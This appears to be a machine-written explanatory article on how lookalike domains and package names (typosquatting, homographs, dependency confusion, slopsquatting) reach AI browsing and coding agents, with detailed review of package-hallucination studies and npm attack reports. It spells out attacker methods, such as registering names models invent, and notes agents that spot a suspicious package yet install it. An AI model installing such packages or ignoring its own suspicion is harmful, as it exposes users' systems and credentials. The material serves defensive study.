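# How browsing and coding agents should handle lookalike domains and package names

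## How misleading names reach an AI agent

A coding agent uses a language model to write software and run commands on a computer. A browsing agent uses one to operate a web browser, where it reads pages, follows links and fills in forms. Both fetch things by name. A coding agent that needs to download web pages from a Python program will run `pip install requests` to install requests, a popular library for that job. A browsing agent that needs to check an order will open the shop's domain, such as apple.com. But a name doesn't guarantee who published the package or who runs the site. Long before agents existed, fraudsters exploited this by registering names that people easily mistake for familiar ones. Language models add a further problem because they sometimes produce names of software that nobody has published.

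### What happens after the command

A package registry is a public store, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, from which one command downloads software by name. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Simple repository API*, an installer puts the name into lower case, replaces every run of dots, hyphens and underscores with a single hyphen, and appends the result to the registry's address, so a request for "Silly_Walk" goes to a page ending in /silly-walk/. That page lists the project's files, normally with a hash for each, which is a short string computed from the file's contents. The installer downloads a suitable file and can use the hash to confirm that it arrived undamaged. However, pip's *Secure installs* warns that a hash from the remote server is not a useful guard against tampering. Such a hash also can't show that the project is the one the agent meant.

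Whoever registers a package name controls the files published under it. Under PyPI's *Name Retention* policy, the first registrant keeps the name even if someone else was already using it for a project elsewhere, and even if that other project becomes the famous one. PyPI's maintainers remove malware and empty placeholder packages, and they block certain names in advance for security reasons. But they can remove a package only after it is published, and some users may have installed it by then.

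A package's code can run during installation or later. An install script is code that runs automatically during installation, and pip's documentation says that a default install "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* explains that when pip builds a package from source, it runs the package's own build program with the user's permissions. Installing a ready-built archive, called a wheel, skips that step, but the package's code still runs when a program imports it. A package can also install a file that Python executes every time it starts. In March 2026 an attacker used such a file in a malicious release of litellm to send cloud credentials to the attacker's server. Litellm is a genuine package, but a lookalike package can do the same things.

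Until July 2026, npm ran the install scripts of every package it installed, including packages needed only by other packages. Andrew Nesbitt's *npms defaults are bad* (2026) describes how an attacker used this against users of the JavaScript library axios. The attacker published a clean version of a package named plain-crypto-js, followed it eighteen hours later with a malicious version, and made a compromised release of axios depend on it, so anyone who installed that release also got the malware. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that npm version 12 no longer runs the scripts of dependencies unless the developer allows them. This blocks the quickest way for a malicious package to run its code. It does little about code that runs when the package is imported, because an agent that installs a package usually goes on to run the program that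 uses it.

Opening a link works in much the same way. The browser looks up the domain to find a server's numerical address, then displays whatever that server sends. On a copied login page, the harm comes from the form instead of an install script, because any password the agent types goes to whoever runs the site. The padlock in the address bar doesn't show that a site is genuine. The Eclectic Light Company's *Unicode spoofing* (2017) noted that a demonstration site imitating Apple's address had a valid security certificate. The certificate confirms that the connection is to a particular domain, and the imitator owned that domain.

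### Five kinds of misleading name

Typosquatting is registering a name that is a letter or two different from a real package or domain name. *AgentGuard* (2026) gives the example of colour-string and color-string, which differ only in the British spelling of "color".

Combosquatting is registering a real brand or package name with a plausible word added. For example, plain-crypto-js adds "plain" to the name of crypto-js, a well-known encryption library. Lev and Potiuk (2024), in *Implicit namespaces for package repositories*, explain why combosquatting is hard to prevent. When a new product comes out, its users may reasonably expect the monitoring company Datadog to publish a package that supports it, and an attacker can register the obvious name, with nothing misspelt, before Datadog does. Datadog can't register every possible combination in advance, so Lev and Potiuk propose letting organisations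 reserve a prefix.

A homograph is a name that looks like another because it uses similar characters, often from another alphabet. An example is apple.com with a Cyrillic letter in place of the "a".

In dependency confusion, a package manager (the program that installs packages, such as pip or npm) is given the correct name but fetches a public package with that name instead of the intended private one. In an example from Nesbitt, a company keeps version 1.2.0 of its internal package acme-utils on a private registry, and an attacker publishes version 99.0.0 of a package with the same name on the public npm registry. A package manager that checks both registries and selects the higher version number installs the attacker's package. In 2021, the security researcher Alex Birsan described using this method to get code into more than 35 large companies, including Apple and Microsoft, and earned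 over $130,000 in rewards for reporting it.

Slopsquatting is registering a package name that language models tend to invent. The underlying error, a reference to a package that does not exist, is called package hallucination. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) describes how the attack works. An attacker searches the output of the same models everyone else uses for package names missing from the registry, and publishes a package under one of them. After that, a user who runs the install command the model suggests gets the attacker's code instead of a "package not found" error. For example, models invented the package name huggingface-cli. A command of that name exists, but the package that supplies it is huggingface_hub. The security researcher Bar Lanyado registered the invented name with an empty package to see what would happen.

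The word "slopsquatting" dates from April 2025. Nesbitt was talking with Seth Larson, a developer at the Python Software Foundation, about how registries' logs of failed lookups would show which non-existent packages people were trying to install. Nesbitt said the attack needed a good name, Larson suggested this one, and Nesbitt posted it on the social network Mastodon, where it spread. It combines "AI slop" with "typosquatting" (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026, *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*).

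These kinds of misleading names can overlap. The name huggingface-cli was made up by a model and is also a brand with a word added, so an attacker who registered it would be both slopsquatting and combosquatting. Lookalike packages and domains can overlap too. *ConfuGuard* (2025) points to the Go programming language, where a package's name begins with a web domain, so a familiar project path under an unfamiliar domain is both a lookalike package and a lookalike address.

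### How far apart two names are

The usual way to look for a typosquat is to compare a name with a list of well-known ones and count the differences. Levenshtein distance, the standard count, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of single characters that turns one string into the other. Write $d(i,j)$ for the distance between the first $i$ characters of name $a$ and the first $j$ characters of name $b$. Then

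$$d(i,j)=\min\{\,d(i-1,j)+1,\;\; d(i,j-1)+1,\;\; d(i-1,j-1)+[a_i\neq b_j]\,\}$$

where the bracket is 1 if the two characters differ and 0 if they match. The three options are a deletion, an insertion, and a substitution (which costs nothing if the characters already agree).

The Levenshtein distance between "reqeusts" and "requests" is 2. The names differ only in their fourth and fifth letters ("eu" instead of "ue"), so two substitutions turn one into the other. One edit isn't enough, because the names are equally long, so it would have to be a substitution, which changes only one letter. But a person who types "reqeusts" has made one mistake, so a common variant, Damerau–Levenshtein distance, adds a fourth option, $d(i-2,j-2)+1$, for two neighbouring letters in swapped order. This reduces the distance to 1.

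Hillah and colleagues built a detector that looks up the packages in model-written code on PyPI and, for each missing name, searches for real packages at Levenshtein distance one. That search would not connect "reqeusts" with "requests", because Levenshtein distance counts two swapped letters as two edits. A filter that allows two edits would connect them, but it would also raise more false alarms, meaning legitimate packages or sites that it flags or refuses.

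False alarms are a serious problem even when a check flags only names one edit apart. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) found 326,000 pairs of npm packages whose names differ by a single character. Very short names nearly always have such a neighbour, and most of the similarities are innocent. Edit distance is also a poor measure of how easily people confuse two names. *SpellBound* (2020) describes a campaign against the package js-sha3 in which all the malicious names were close to the target by Levenshtein distance, yet some were unlikely to fool anybody. Conversely, python-nmap and nmap-python, a pair that *AgentGuard* lists, are easy to mix up but ten edits apart.

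A similarity filter can work against typosquatting because a typosquat's name has to be close to a popular one, and the defender knows which names are popular. But a name invented by a model may not be based on any real package, since the model combines words that suit the task. Spracklen and colleagues measured the edit distance from each of 76,489 invented Python names to the nearest real package name. Only 13.4% were one or two edits away, while 37.9% were three to five away and 48.6% were six or more. A two-edit filter would therefore have missed about 87% of them, even if it compared them with every real package. Raising the limit isn't a good fix, because at five edits every five-letter name matches every other five-letter name.

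Hillah and colleagues cite this study for the claim that invented names tend to closely resemble those of real packages, but its counts show the opposite. The counts come from models of 2023 and 2024, and newer models may make different mistakes. Still, the results suggest that similarity filters would work poorly against slopsquatting.

### Characters that look alike

Homographs look alike but use different characters, so they need a different test. The internet's directory of domain names uses plain ASCII (unaccented Latin letters, digits and hyphens). Browsers convert names in other alphabets to ASCII with an encoding that *Punycode* (Costello, 2003) specifies. The encoding copies the ASCII letters in order, adds a hyphen, and packs the remaining characters and their positions into a short code. A separate prefix, "xn--", marks the result as encoded.

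For apple.com with a Cyrillic first letter, the ASCII letters that remain are "pple", and the full result is xn--pple-43d.com. The "43d" can be unpacked by hand. In Punycode the characters 4, 3 and d stand for the digits 30, 29 and 3, and their weights here are 1, 35 and 1,225, so the number is

$$30 + 29\times 35 + 3\times 1225 = 4720.$$

A letter could be added to "pple" in five places, so the decoder divides by five and gets 944 with remainder 0. The remainder gives the new letter's position, with 0 meaning the front, and the quotient identifies the character. Counting starts at 128, the first number after ASCII, so the character's number is 128 + 944 = 1072 (430 in hexadecimal), which is the Cyrillic small "а" in Unicode.

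*Phishing with Unicode Domains* (Zheng, 2017) explains that browsers generally show a domain name's encoded form as a warning when the name mixes alphabets, so a user would see xn--pple-43d.com instead of the readable form. Zheng got around this rule by registering a lookalike of apple.com written entirely in Cyrillic letters. Chrome, Firefox and Opera showed what appeared to be Apple's address. Chrome's developers fixed this within months, but Firefox's developers left domain owners to watch for such names and register them first.

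In the current Unicode standard, *Unicode Security Mechanisms*, Davis and Suignard (2025) give a more general test. It replaces each character in a name with a representative of the group it resembles. The result is called a skeleton, and two names are confusable if their skeletons match. Ordinary "paypal" has the same skeleton as a version with Cyrillic letters, and "scope" in Latin letters has the same skeleton as its all-Cyrillic double. Strings that differ only in having a digit 1 for a lowercase L also match. This test also produces false alarms. Davis and Suignard caution that a search for all-Cyrillic or all-Latin doubles will flag many legitimate words because the two alphabets share so many shapes. PyPI project names cannot contain Cyrillic lookalikes, since they are limited to ASCII letters, digits and a few punctuation marks.

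Davis and Suignard remark that a machine can easily tell two character sequences apart, while a person may find it very hard. A browsing agent can be in either position, depending on whether its software gives it text or screenshots. In text, a Cyrillic letter is a different character from its Latin lookalike, and if the software passes on the encoded form, the address begins with "xn--". In a screenshot, the two letters are indistinguishable if the browser shows the readable form in a font that draws them the same way, and the address is missing entirely if the screenshot leaves out the address bar. But a screenshot preserves things that extracted text may lose, such as a warning symbol or a clumsily copied logo. A plain typosquat is visible in both the text and the image of an address.

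A language model may well treat an oddly spelled name as the familiar one, even when the difference is in its input. An ordinary program that compares an address with a stored one character by character will always catch a Cyrillic letter swapped in for a Latin one, but a model has no such step built in.

### Where the bad name comes from

A misleading name can enter an agent's work from the model's memory, from a document, from an attacker's message or from the user.

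The invented names come from the model's memory. In Spracklen and colleagues' sample, 8.7% of the invented Python names were real JavaScript packages, and almost none were packages that had disappeared from PyPI. Nesbitt speculates that models may also have learned the names of companies' private packages from leaked code and will suggest them to outsiders as well as employees. That would combine slopsquatting with dependency confusion, though Nesbitt knew of no actual case. How often models invent names depends heavily on the model and the task. The rate ranges from more than a fifth of suggested packages for the open-source models of 2023 and 2024 to almost none on ordinary programming prompts in Hillah and colleagues' recent test.

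Documents such as tutorials, project instructions and agent skills supply names that the model would never have produced by itself. Agent skills are text files of instructions that an agent loads for a kind of task and may carry out as commands. A well-meaning writer may mention an unclaimed name, one that documents or models refer to but nobody has registered, and the name becomes dangerous once somebody registers it. Dependency lists also supply names. In the axios attack, plain-crypto-js was listed as a dependency of axios, a package people had good reason to trust, so an agent installing axios would have fetched it without choosing it.

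An attacker who writes a message, such as an email or a comment containing a link, chooses both the name and the words around it. Homographs mostly arrive this way, since people rarely type a Cyrillic letter into an English name by accident. The oldest and most innocent source is the user's own typo. If a user asks the agent to install "reqeusts", the agent can copy the mistake, silently correct it, or ask what the user meant.

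Most remedies address only some of these sources. Training a model to invent fewer names does not help with a user's typing error or a poisoned web page. A check at the moment of installation covers all four sources, since every name goes through the same lookup, but it has to test for the right thing. The simplest check tests whether the package exists. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) points out that this catches a made-up name only while nobody has registered it, when the install would fail anyway. Once an attacker registers the name, the package passes the check.

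How dangerous misleading names are for agents depends on how often agents meet them in ordinary work, whether they notice them, and whether noticing changes what they do. These are empirical questions. An agent may have a detection-action gap, meaning that it recognises a site or package as suspicious and goes ahead anyway.

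## Sampling studies of the package names that models invent

Slopsquatting depends on models inventing package names, and an invented name is more useful to an attacker if models keep producing it. Researchers use sampling to measure how often models invent names and how often they repeat them. They estimate the rate of invention by giving a model thousands of programming questions and counting how many of the packages in its answers don't exist. Published rates for individual models range from about 2% to almost 48%, partly because the models differ and partly because researchers count in different ways.

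### How a sampling study works

Researchers first collect questions. They take real ones from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, or have a language model write them from the descriptions of real packages. A question written from a description always has at least one real package that fits it.

Next, the researchers extract package names from the answers. An install command such as `pip install requests` includes the package name, but most answers contain no such command. The researchers can also read the import statements, which load outside code into a program. However, these statements contain module names, which can differ from the names of the packages that supply the modules. For example, programmers install a popular image library as Pillow but import it as PIL.

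Finally, the researchers look up every name in the registry and count the missing ones. The usual measure is

$$\text{package hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{mentions of packages that do not exist}}{\text{all mentions of packages}}$$

In an example from *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was prompted for code to set up a monitoring toolkit. Its code loads `@opentelemetry/auto` and `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`. Only the second package is on npm, so the code adds two mentions to the count, one of them invented. An attacker couldn't use the invented name, because the prefix "@opentelemetry" already belongs to someone and npm won't let anyone else publish under it.

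### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen and colleagues tested three commercial GPT models and 13 open models. For half of their prompts, they took the 20 most upvoted Stack Overflow questions under each of 240 topic tags. For the other half, Llama 2 wrote prompts from the descriptions of the most downloaded packages. They built each half twice, once from material popular in 2023 and once from older material. Fourteen models answered in both Python and JavaScript, and two in Python only. That made 30 tests of 19,200 answers each, or 576,000 code samples.

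The researchers collected package names from install commands rather than import statements, since a module name doesn't reliably identify a package. Install commands appeared in only 7% of the output. The researchers also showed the same model the code it had just written and asked which packages the code needed, and separately repeated the original question and asked which packages would help. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from lists of all PyPI and npm packages dated 10 January 2024.

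The models mentioned packages 2.23 million times, and 440,445 of those mentions (19.7%) were of invented packages, with 205,474 different names. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates, 3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript, and CodeLlama 7B had the highest, 26% and 36%. Lanyado had earlier reported rates above 20% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, four to six times what Spracklen and colleagues found for the same models, so the rate evidently depends on the questions and how inventions are counted as well as on the model.

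To test whether the errors were random, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back in all ten runs, and in 39% it never came back. The names that persist are the ones useful to an attacker. Some of the repetition may come from the models' temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are. In the main experiment, the open models listed their packages at a temperature of 0.01, which makes answers to the same prompt nearly identical. People who use a model at ordinary settings might see less repetition.

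Models also invent more package names at higher temperatures. For the OpenAI models, the rate rose only slightly between temperatures of 0 and 1, then sharply, reaching 8.9% for GPT-4 and 31.8% for GPT-3.5 at the maximum of 2. Models that used a wider range of packages also tended to invent more, and those with the lowest rates mostly used well-known packages.

Spracklen and colleagues showed four models a mix of real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek were right more than 75% of the time, even about names they had invented themselves, but CodeLlama called nearly every name valid. So a model can write a name into a program that it would reject if asked about it directly.

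### Model size and programming language

*Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models in three programming languages. The rate of invented names varied with the language, and larger models generally invented fewer. Its rates are per prompt, so they aren't directly comparable with those of Spracklen and colleagues.

Size still makes a large difference among small models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with one to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). It gave each model 1,000 questions in each of Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust, and compared the answers with registry lists from March 2026. Overall rates of invented names ranged from 16.1% for Mistral 7B to 47.9% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. In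 the three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model's rate was 18 to 20 percentage points lower. Ruby and Rust were generally harder than Python and JavaScript.

These models are weak by current standards, but developers run models of this size on their own computers. The prompt probably also raised the rates, because it required the model to respond with only a list of packages. This pushes a model to name something even when it has nothing suitable to name.

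### The 2026 replication

Churilov repeated the 2024 study with five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. In April 2026 each model answered Spracklen and colleagues' questions once, giving 199,840 answers, excluding a handful that went missing. Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements, then removed names that no registry would accept and import names that belong to real packages.

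Churilov fixed the plan for the registry check in advance and looked up each name on the live registries on 7 and 8 November 2026, using two independent methods each day. A name counted as missing only if all four lookups showed no such package. If a package existed, Churilov compared its creation date with the time of the model's answer, so a name that a model gave in April still counted as invented if somebody registered it in the summer.

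| Model | Invented, % of all mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invention, % | Refusals, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 2.34 | 1.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 2.75 | 18.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 5.64 | 2.74 | 3.39 | 8.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 2.66 | 1.97 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 5.95 | 2.67 | 2.15 | 31.51 |

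Invented names made up between 3.63% and 5.02% of the package mentions from each of the five models, and the three highest rates are too close to rank. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, had a rate similar to those of the commercial models, whereas the open models of 2024 invented names four times as often as commercial ones. The results of Djire and colleagues show that this gap has closed only for the strongest open models. Churilov has no explanation for why Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower rate than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, when larger models usually invent fewer names.

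Churilov concludes that the best models of 2026 are about level with the best of 2024, comparing Haiku's 3.63% with GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%. But the GPT-4 Turbo figure covers only Python, while Haiku's covers Python and JavaScript. Haiku is worse than GPT-4 Turbo in Python, at 4.38% against 3.59%, but better in JavaScript, at 2.04% against 4.00%. The group averages also rose in Python and fell in JavaScript. The three commercial models of 2024 averaged 4.5% in Python and 6.0% in JavaScript, and the five models of 2026 averaged 5.3% and 2.4%.

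The improvement in JavaScript is large enough that it's probably real. The rise in Python may come from the counting instead.

Churilov describes the extraction of package names as following Spracklen and colleagues, but they had rejected import statements as a source of names. Churilov's table of import names covers about 1,157 common cases, so the study still counts rarer names as invented even when the code is correct, a problem that mainly affects Python.

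Models also invented more of the package names they mentioned when the prompts had been written by a model from package descriptions (about 5%) than when the prompts were Stack Overflow questions (2% to 3%). For both kinds of prompt, the rate was higher for material from 2023 than for older material. Spracklen and colleagues had seen the same pattern and attributed it partly to topics that were too new for the training data. Those topics were three years old by 2026, so newness can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps they are less widely discussed.

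### Names that several models invent

In 2024, 81% of the invented names each came from only one of the 16 models, so an attacker would have had to pick a model and study it. Churilov's results suggest that current models share more errors, at least among the names they produce most often.

The overlap between two models' sets of invented names, $A$ and $B$, can be expressed as their Jaccard similarity:

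$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The overlap between two models is the number of package names that both invented divided by the number that at least one of them invented. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest overlap, at 0.34 (344 of 1,005 names). The average over all pairs was 0.22.

All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These are under 5% of the 2,282 different names in the study, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42%. An attacker who registered a few dozen of them could reach users of every model tested. However, each shared name appeared about 26 times on average across nearly 200,000 answers. This fits with *WildCode Revisited* (2025), which examined code from real chatbot conversations and found that module names occurring in hundreds of snippets were never invented.

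Attackers could register only some of the 104 names. Four use a prefix controlled by the developers of Ember, a JavaScript framework, and PyPI blocks some of the others. PyPI's security team reported that outsiders could register 41 names on an earlier version of the list, but there is no such count for the corrected version. People registered only about 1% of all the invented names within six months.

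Churilov suggests two reasons why different companies' models invent the same package names. Tutorials often refer to a package by its module name or a nickname, and the companies train their models on much the same tutorials. Models also extend naming patterns too far. For instance, Ember's modules have names that look like those of separate packages, but they come only as part of the main Ember package.

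The shared names also look more like real package names than those invented in 2024 did. Of the 104 shared names, 54 are one edit away from a registered package, whereas only 13.4% of the earlier invented Python names were within two edits of one. A similarity filter would therefore catch a larger share of the shared names than of invented names in general, but it would still raise many false alarms.

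### Why Churilov withdrew the earlier figures

The first three versions of Churilov's paper reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10% and a list of 127 shared names. Version 4, from November 2026, replaces all of these numbers, but the old ones still circulate, for example on a conference page from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026).

The earlier versions had two main faults. They compared names with package lists from 2025, so they counted packages that appeared between the date of the list and the experiment as invented. They also treated the import names of real packages as package names, so they counted correct code as wrong.

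Churilov removed 296 of the 1,394 mentions counted as invented for Claude Haiku 4.5, leaving 1,098. Of those removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 were packages that already existed when the model named them, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept. The remaining 12 were unclear cases and a spelling variant. The other models' rates also fell by about a fifth.

Churilov's stored data also gave 139 shared names instead of the published 127. The new check removed 35 of these, including 26 that came only from correct import statements.

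With roughly 20,000 to 34,000 package mentions per model, chance alone would shift these rates by only 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points either way. Correcting the counting errors shifted them by one point or more, and larger samples would not have reduced those errors.

### What counts as an invention

Studies can also overstate how often models invent Python packages by counting standard library modules as inventions. These modules, such as `math` and `json`, come with Python, and most have no page on PyPI. Djire and colleagues calculated their Python rates with and without them. Counting them as inventions raised the average rate from 24.7% to 32.3% at ordinary settings, and by as much as 9.4 points under one of the defences they tested. They argue that earlier studies overstated their rates in this way, but they demonstrated the effect only on their own data. Churilov looked for the same error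 in the earlier versions' candidates and found none.

In *Names Can Hurt*, the first version of a detector for small local models flagged invented packages in 79% of runs, even after a retry. It mistook ordinary English words and abbreviations for package names. Better extraction reduced the figure to 57%, and a table of 24 import names and a software fix brought it to about 30%. The prompts overlapped but weren't identical, so the size of each reduction is approximate.

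Even the paper's final count is doubtful. Half of the names it flagged existed on PyPI, and the paper describes them as squats or low-quality lookalikes because their registry records looked suspicious. But 36 of those 90 flags were for "pil", and correct code imports Pillow as PIL. The danger comes if an agent reads an error about a missing PIL module and tries to install a package of that name. To allow for correct imports like this one, Churilov counts an import name as an invention only if a model also used it in an install command.

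Studies also differ in which names they count as invented. Spracklen and colleagues treated any name on their registry list as real, including names that attackers might already have registered, so they regard their rates as a lower bound. Krishna and colleagues also count packages registered after the model's training data ended, reasoning that the model couldn't have known about them. For Go, where package names are web addresses, *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) treats a package as invented if its address can't be reached, but a network fault could also make a real package unreachable.

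The rate of invented names also depends on whether it is calculated per package mention or per answer. Haiku's almost 40,000 answers contained about 30,000 package mentions. Invented names made up 3.63% of those mentions but appeared in only 2.34% of answers, because many answers mentioned no package. The per-mention rate measures how reliable a suggested name is, while the per-answer rate is closer to how often a developer would run into an invented one.

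Long lists can also distort the measured rate of invented names. If a model answers one question with two real packages and another with eight packages, four of them invented, pooling the mentions gives 4 out of 10, or 40%. Averaging the two answers' rates, 0% and 50%, gives 25%. For the smallest Qwen model in Rust, Djire and colleagues got 63.1% by pooling and 39.8% by averaging, because the model's longest lists also had the highest shares of invented names.

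Refusals can reverse a model's ranking. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented names per mention in Churilov's table but the lowest per answer, largely because it gave no usable code for 31.51% of the questions. Without those answers, its rate per answer is about 3.1%, in the middle of the five models. Churilov counts a bare "none" as a refusal, though it can be a reasonable reply to a question that needs no code.

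### From sampled answers to agents at work

The models in these studies answered from memory, but an agent can search the web, query the registry, or try an installation and read the error. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting* reports that coding agents with reasoning and live web search invented about half as many names as models alone. DepScope (2026), which offers a package-checking tool, tested models with and without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a false package in 12 of 30 cases without the tool and in 1 of 30 with it, while Claude Opus 4.7 recommended none either way. DepScope's test is weak evidence because the vendor tested its own product, used only 30 prompts, and put the false name into each prompt.

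Djire and colleagues found that planting a false name by itself raised their models' rates by up to 45 percentage points. In *Names Can Hurt*, the share of runs that still had flagged names after a retry was zero on data-engineering tasks and 73% on prompts designed as bait. A rate measured on ordinary questions is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will behave when it reads a web page on which someone has planted a package name.

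Churilov's questions have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make the rates too low. Each model answered each question only once, so the results can't be used to update the finding that 43% of names recur every time. The five models also don't represent the best available, because GPT-5.4-mini ran with minimal reasoning, neither Claude model used extended thinking, and newer models have come out since April 2026.

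Real projects also call for new packages less often than these questions do. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) written by coding agents. Agents imported libraries in 29.5% of them but added a new dependency in only 1.3%. As an illustration, if 5% of those additions were invented names, about one pull request in 1,500 would contain one. But finished pull requests are a poor record of what an agent tried. An agent may install a package, find that it doesn't help and remove it, and by then any malicious install script has already run.

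## Registry records and reports of attacks

Registry records show whether anyone has registered the package names that models invent. In the November 2026 registry check, Churilov found that people had registered 25 (1.1%) of the 2,282 names that models had invented in April, and that at least one of the 25 packages was malware.

### A list published by accident

Churilov also unintentionally tested whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. On 29 April 2026, Churilov privately sent the list of names that all five models had invented to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a security company. The next day, Churilov put the same list in a public code repository by mistake, where it stayed until 7 November. People downloaded an archived copy 20 times. Early versions of the paper also printed some of the names. The rest of the invented names never became public, so they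 could serve as a comparison.

A name that five models invent may be more obvious than one that a single model invents, so people might register it more often anyway. Churilov therefore used the names that exactly four of the five models had invented as the main comparison group. Limiting the comparison to names of similar length and frequency left 87 published and 101 unpublished names. Churilov's own records are the only evidence that this plan predates the registry check.

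People had registered none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 unpublished ones, a difference of −2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.9 to +2.5). Across all the names, people had registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group.

Publication had no detectable effect, but the study could have missed a large one. Churilov calculates that it had a good chance (80%) of detecting an increase only if publication raised the registration rate from 1% to about 10.5%, which would mean about nine registrations among the 87 names. The upper limit of +2.5 points sounds tight, yet an increase of that size would more than triple a rate of 1%. The limit also depends on the two registrations in the comparison group, which could be chance. If none of $n$ names is registered, the upper end of the 95% interval for their true rate is

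$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}=\frac{1.96^2}{87+1.96^2}\approx 4.2\%$$

by the method Churilov uses. That is about four times the ordinary rate.

Registry rules weaken the test further because they prevent outsiders from registering some of the published names. If half of the 87 names were blocked this way, the upper limit for the others would be about 8%. The list may also have had few readers. The experiment is therefore a poor reason to start printing invented names freely.

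### What people registered

Of the 25 new packages, 22 were on PyPI and three on npm. Among the unpublished names, the earliest registration came 13 days after the test period began, and the median was 89 days.

Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of these packages. Of the 24 registered under unpublished names, 22 contain files that could be harmless or malicious, one is an empty placeholder that its publisher describes as a reservation, and one was malware, which npm removed. Churilov examined the single package registered under a published name, without running it, and found a description file but no code. Somebody may have registered that name to keep attackers from using it.

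The malware on npm comes closest in these records to a confirmed case of slopsquatting, because a model produced the name before an attacker registered it. Even so, the attacker may not have got the name from a model, since a person might think of the same name.

Besides the 25 new registrations, the models suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the models were asked, 13 on npm and ten on PyPI. Attackers may have chosen these names because earlier models suggested them, but the models may equally have learned them from web pages that mentioned the packages. Churilov calls such names natural targets for slopsquatting, but the 13 on npm are less so because npm has replaced the malware with harmless placeholders that it controls. The ten PyPI packages are gone, so the danger depends on whether PyPI has blocked their names.

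These counts allow a rough estimate of how often a model suggests a newly registered malicious package. Suppose 4% of the packages a model mentions are invented. If one invented name in 2,282 leads to malware, then about one mention in 57,000 does. If all 25 new packages were malicious, the rate would be about one in 2,300. But this assumes that attackers are as likely to register names that models invent rarely as names they invent often, and a sensible attacker would prefer the latter.

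### A shortened name

To show that a reported attack was slopsquatting, an investigator needs evidence that models produced the name before the attacker registered it. Most reports lack this evidence and base their claims about the attacker's method on how the name looks.

The malicious npm package unused-imports has a name similar to that of the genuine eslint-plugin-unused-imports, an add-on for ESLint, a program that checks JavaScript code for mistakes. In *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas, who writes for the security company Aikido, uses a hypothetical exchange to show how an AI assistant might suggest the shorter name to a developer who then accepts it. Durnas calls the package "potentially" an intentional slopsquatting attack and says that Aikido can't prove what attackers intend with such names.

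A model could well shorten the name this way, but so could a person. ESLint's configuration files let developers leave out the "eslint-plugin-" prefix, so anyone who reads one may see the add-on listed as "unused-imports" and try to install that. An attacker who knew this wouldn't have needed a language model to find the name. A similarity filter would not have helped, because the two names differ by 14 characters.

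Durnas reports that the package still had 233 downloads a week in early February. This count doesn't show that AI models caused the downloads, which could also have come from other packages that depend on it, old documentation, automated scanners, or mirrors. npm has since put the name under a security hold, and any downloads after the hold began would have fetched a harmless placeholder.

Red Hot Cyber also calls another npm campaign, which stole developers' access tokens, slopsquatting. It says many of the campaign's packages posed as GitLab and Apache tools. Names that borrow a well-known brand fit the definition of combosquatting at least as well.

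### Hundreds of packages named after one bank's software

The slopsquatting label is most doubtful for the largest campaign, in which an attacker published hundreds of malicious npm packages within 48 hours in early August 2026. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* is the best-known description of the campaign, but its text made a weaker claim than its title. The Hacker News (2026) quoted OpenSourceMalware's Paul McCarty saying that the packages "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names".

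Other sources described the names differently. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) reported that the attacker combined recurring terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl" ("buy now, pay later") with other words. It did not call this slopsquatting. ThaiCERT's *Over 800 Malicious npm Packages Found Distributing Cross-Platform Malware* (2026), which appears to cover the same campaign, classed the names as typosquats of widely used packages. OSV's *MAL-2026-13127* (2026), the public database's malware record for one of the packages, described that package's name as a misuse of a payments brand.

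The security company CloudSEK (2026) better explains the names, which appear to copy the private package names of T-Bank, a Russian financial group formerly called Tinkoff. CloudSEK attributed 850 of 993 packages to the bank from their prefixes alone, and most of the others had generic banking names consistent with the same source. Some names contained paths to particular internal services for business banking, leasing and data storage. These paths are too specific to have been guessed, and CloudSEK concludes that the attacker had a real inventory of the bank's systems.

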